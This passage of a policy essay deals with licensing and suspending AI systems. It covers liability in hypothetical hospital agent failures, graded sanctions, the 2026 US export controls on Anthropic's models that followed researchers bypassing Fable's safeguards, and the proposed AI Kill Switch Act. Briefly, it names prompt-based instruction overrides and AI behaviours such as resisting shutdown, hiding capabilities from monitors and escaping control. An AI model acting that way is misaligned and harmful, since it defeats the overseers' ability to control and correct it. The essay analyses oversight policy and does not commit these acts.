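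For licensed systems, the presumption should fall on the integrator instead. The coordinating program's developer may sell it to hundreds of companies and not know what they connect to it. A licence also removes some of Srinivasan's difficulty, because the illustrative schedule allows links only to listed systems, so the integrator will have chosen every outside agent that the coordinator can use. The integrator could rebut the presumption only with good records, which gives it a reason to keep them.

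### Three failures in the hospital service

Suppose an update to the email tool mishandles accented letters, so the tool treats an unlisted address as a listed one and sends a patient's details to a stranger. The tool is defective because its licence guarantees that it blocks unlisted addresses. The authority should order the tool's maker to fix it and to warn every integrator that uses it. If the integrator ran the required tests before installing the update, it did nothing wrong. It should still compensate the hospital and recover the money from the maker, because the hospital has no contract with the maker and may not know its name.

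In the next case, every part works as its licence describes, but a password leaks because the integrator left the test runner connected to the internet, which the code model's licence forbids. The integrator is responsible. The model's developer might share the blame if its conditions were too vague to follow, a common problem with the instructions for radio modules. If the hospital's staff had reconnected the test runner, the hospital would be responsible.

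The hardest case is a harmful interaction between parts that all comply. The hospital also has a scheduling agent from another company, which forbids restarts while a ward is busy. The code-maintenance service must wait for permission before it installs anything. One ward is always busy, so a security fix goes uninstalled for six weeks, and an attacker uses the flaw it would have fixed to lock the ward's records.

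No company broke a rule here, but someone has to prevent this from happening again. The company that asked the authority to approve the link between the two systems should have to test them together and correct the fault. If nobody asked for approval, whoever connected the systems should be held responsible. A fine would be unfair if the responsible company had run sensible tests and missed an unusual case. An order to let urgent fixes override the scheduling agent after 48 hours would be enough.

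### From a correction order to withdrawal

An authority whose only sanction is to withdraw a licence will hesitate to use it, especially against a hospital's supplier, so it also needs several less severe measures.

| Sanction | When it fits | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correction order | The company can fix the breach before it does much harm | Separate the coordinator's notes for each hospital within 14 days |
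| Lower scale limit | The harm grows with the amount of work | Run 20 agents instead of 200 until the service passes a new leak test |
| Closed link | One connection causes the danger | Disconnect the scheduling agent |
| Suspension | No smaller measure makes the system safe enough in the meantime | Finish or reverse current installations, then stop |
| Withdrawal | The company deceived the authority or repeatedly ignored its orders | Move the hospitals to another supplier by a fixed date |
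| Fine | The company profited from the breach or was careless | Charge more than it saved by skipping tests |

The lower limit would cut expected leaks by about 90 per cent if each agent still leaked at the same rate. It would also cut the service's capacity from 2,000 repositories a day to 200, so the order should let the company put urgent security fixes first.

Fines are meant to deter violations, since paying one doesn't make a system any safer. The hospital company could save $960,000 a year by skipping its quarterly tests. If it had a one-in-three chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed about $2.9 million for skipping them to lose money on average. An authority can combine a fine with any of the other measures, but it shouldn't delay an urgent suspension to work out the amount.

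### When 400 systems depend on one model

Suppose the authority has licensed 1,000 systems, 400 of which are registered as using the same model. Researchers then discover that a certain phrase in a file makes the model ignore its instructions. If the authority suspends the model's part licence, all 400 systems stop, including those that never read files from outsiders.

A rough test is to compare the harm from continuing with the cost of stopping. Let *p* be the chance that one system has a serious accident on a given day, *L* the cost of the accident and *c* the cost of stopping that system for a day. Immediate suspension is worthwhile if

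*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose *c* is $20,000. If an accident costs $10 million, *p* has to exceed one in 500, which would mean an accident about every 30 hours across the 400 systems. If an accident costs $1 billion, *p* only has to exceed one in 50,000, or an accident about every four months. The same flaw could therefore justify immediately stopping the systems that control power grids while giving online shops a month to replace the model.

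The harm caused by stopping a system also varies. A hospital can manage without code maintenance for a few days, because its existing software keeps running, but it might not manage an hour without a system that delivers prescriptions to the wards.

| Response | What happens to the 400 systems | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate suspension | All stop within hours | Stopping them may do more harm than the flaw |
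| Transition period | They continue, with restrictions, until a fixed date | Attackers have time to use the flaw |
| Approved substitute | They switch to a model that each integrator has already tested | Testing costs money in advance, and the substitute may have the same flaw |

The Commerce Department allowed a transition period when it tightened controls on advanced chips in November 2026. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that the owner or operator of a large data centre that uses covered chips needs a licence if it starts serving companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 760 H100 chips. Data centres that already supplied such customers with a lot of computing have 90 days to get a licence. Ninety days is reasonable for a gradual risk but much too long for a flaw that criminals are already using.

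A substitute is the best option if it is ready. A full leak test costs $240,000, so preparing a substitute for each of the 400 systems would cost $96 million. If the companies waited until a suspension, they would probably have to spend the same amount, but all at once. If officials could review ten changed systems every working day, the last company would wait eight weeks. The authority should require a tested substitute for systems that people can't safely do without, and let the companies responsible for the other systems decide whether to pay for one.

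Replacing a withdrawn model can also create a new shared weakness. If 400 of 1,000 systems switch to the most popular alternative, and 300 others already use it, 700 will then depend on it. An earlier version of the withdrawn model is easier to install but may fail in the same way.

### The export controls of June 2026

The United States tried immediate suspension in June 2026, without a licensing law. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

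According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

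The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main demand, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (a Bloomberg report), was that Anthropic get an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign person access. The requirement would last until further notice, and violating it could bring civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions.

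The letter relied on a 2018 export-control law and on a rule about goods that foreign military intelligence might use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two ways in which the letter was new. The Commerce Department appeared to treat a model itself as controlled technology, rather than its weights or source code. It also treated access over the internet as an export, although it had published advice since 2009 that using cloud software remotely is not an export.

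#### The administration's case

Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that this raised concern in the White House about China's access to the model. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the concerns.

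Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that it was based on the government's evaluation of the risk of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He added that a letter of this kind doesn't need the review by other departments that a licence application does.

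Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. If a trick could unlock the same abilities in Fable, hundreds of millions of people might be able to use them. That was a serious possibility, and the government could reasonably want to rule it out before leaving Fable online.

#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique unlocked nothing of the kind. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had warned in its 12 June statement that a standard this strict would halt almost all new releases, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques.

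These tests are good evidence that the reported examples added little danger, but they don't prove that nobody could have used the technique to do something more dangerous. Officials couldn't know on the first day whether anyone could, so a brief restriction would have been easier to defend than an open-ended order without reasons. On 18 June four House members from both parties asked whether the department had first given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. In the same letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether officials had tested rival models against the same standard and what it would take to lift the order.

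#### The effect on customers

The order named one company but interrupted products from many others. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for internal tools, customer workflows and autonomous agents that called either model, perhaps through a setting that selects the newest model. They also needed to check what their software would do when the model didn't respond.

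Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its complaint called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechSpot reports that Legion also claimed each day without the model eroded its ability to survive. Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the shutdown.

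Suspending a shared model could probably do more damage than it did in this episode, because few companies could have rebuilt a product around Fable in three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed online. A model that had been in use for a year would have been much harder to replace.

The hospital service's licence lists the exact version of each model, so switching to an older Claude model would also have breached the licence unless the authority had already approved the substitute. If a licensing scheme has no plan for such substitutions, suspending one model could stop hundreds of services, even when a reasonable alternative is available.

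#### How the controls ended

On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests. It stopped the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Fable passes a blocked request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, faster warnings about serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

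This solution resembles two of the milder measures described above, a restricted function and an approved substitute. If the order had required them at the start, with a deadline, most customers might have kept their access.

### Whether this was licensing

Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the letter, disclaimed any mandatory licence for AI models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration created one anyway. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners. It reportedly got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The administration declined to publish the voluntary framework it completed in August.

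The benchmark that determines which models the framework covers is classified, so a developer can learn whether its model qualifies only by taking part, as Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The government also helps choose the "trusted partners" who get early access, which makes taking part commercially valuable. Nothing compels developers to take part, but Reddy finds it unlikely that they will ignore the framework after June. Kessler supported that reading when he told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution.

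The arrangement for the two Anthropic models closely resembles a licence, because the company needed permission before giving foreigners access, the government set terms, and officials announced their approval. The resemblance is weaker for other developers, who would risk a similar letter if they declined to join the framework but wouldn't break any law by releasing their models. The most important difference from the licences in earlier sections is that nobody outside the government could read the criteria, so developers and integrators couldn't tell in advance whether a model would pass.

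Legion's lawsuit might have clarified whether the government had this power. But according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, the company dropped the case after access returned, so no court ruled on the question.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would give the Department of Homeland Security an explicit shutdown power. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still in committee by late November, though Lieu wanted a vote before the end of this Congress.

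The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to an AI system if its development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices and the company offering it had at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous year. The definition includes companies that run a system built on someone else's model, so the Act could cover a very large integrator. It would not cover the code-maintenance company, which is too small, or copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

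The Act would require the companies it covers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, and moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. These provisions make the bill much better suited to shared parts than the June letter was.

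The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

1. the system resists a lawful instruction to shut down;
2. it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
3. it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. it escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

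The bill might not have applied to either the Hugging Face breach or the problems with Anthropic's models, though Lieu's office presents it as an answer to both. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The Amazon researchers found a weakness before any known harm, and their work would probably count as structured testing.

In another respect the list is very broad, because the third kind of incident requires no harm. An agent's failure to log one trivial action could qualify, and a model with millions of users may make that mistake every day. The order would have to be proportionate, but the Secretary would have a lot of freedom in choosing which company to act against.

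Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Thierer also warns that companies might do only what the official standard requires instead of competing on safety. The concern about speed is a strong argument against relying on government orders but a weaker one against requiring the switch, since the company running the system will usually notice a problem first and can use the switch without waiting for an order.

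### Appeals and political misuse

Appeals are hard to design because a dangerous system may have to stop before anyone can hear the case. The table compares the June letter and the bill with an invented rule for a licensing law.

| | June 2026 letter | AI Kill Switch Act | Possible licensing rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons | None in the letter | Report to Congress | Written reasons to the company at once, and a public version within 30 days |
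| Duration | Until further notice | No limit in the bill | 14 days, unless an independent panel renews it |
| Challenge | A customer's lawsuit, which ended without a ruling | Petition to the department within 48 hours, with a decision due in five days; appeal to a federal court within 60 days | Hearing before the panel within 72 hours |
| Effect during the challenge | Order stayed in force | Petition doesn't pause the order | Order stays in force, but the panel can replace it with a milder one |
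| Customers | No notice before the shutdown | Notice as far as practicable, but no right to petition | Notice, and a right to be heard if their own licensed systems have stopped |

Under the bill, the department that issued the order would also decide the first challenge, and if it didn't reply within five days, the petition would fail. A court might take months. In June Legion sued 11 days after the order, and the controls ended a week later, so an ordinary lawsuit was too slow to make any difference.

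Customers need their own right to a hearing because their interests may differ from the developer's. A large developer might accept a long suspension of one model to stay on good terms with the government, but an integrator whose only product uses that model could go bankrupt in the meantime.

A power to suspend a model can also be used to punish its developer. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of Claude. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* explains that the company had insisted on safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This doesn't show that the June letter was retaliation, and the Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But the letter gave no reasons, so outsiders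 couldn't tell whether the decision was based on security or politics.

The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of worse abuse. A president could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. When systems share parts, officials could also harm a company without naming it. For example, they could suspend a model that a news service they disliked depended on, and present the effect on the news service as an accident.

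Congress could require disclosure, guarantee access to the courts and give itself the right to overrule a restriction, as the Center for American Progress proposes. A licensing law should also make officials run the same test on comparable models before extending a suspension beyond the first 14 days. In June that would have meant trying Amazon's technique on Fable's competitors. If the competitors had produced the same results, the department would have had to restrict them too or let Fable return.
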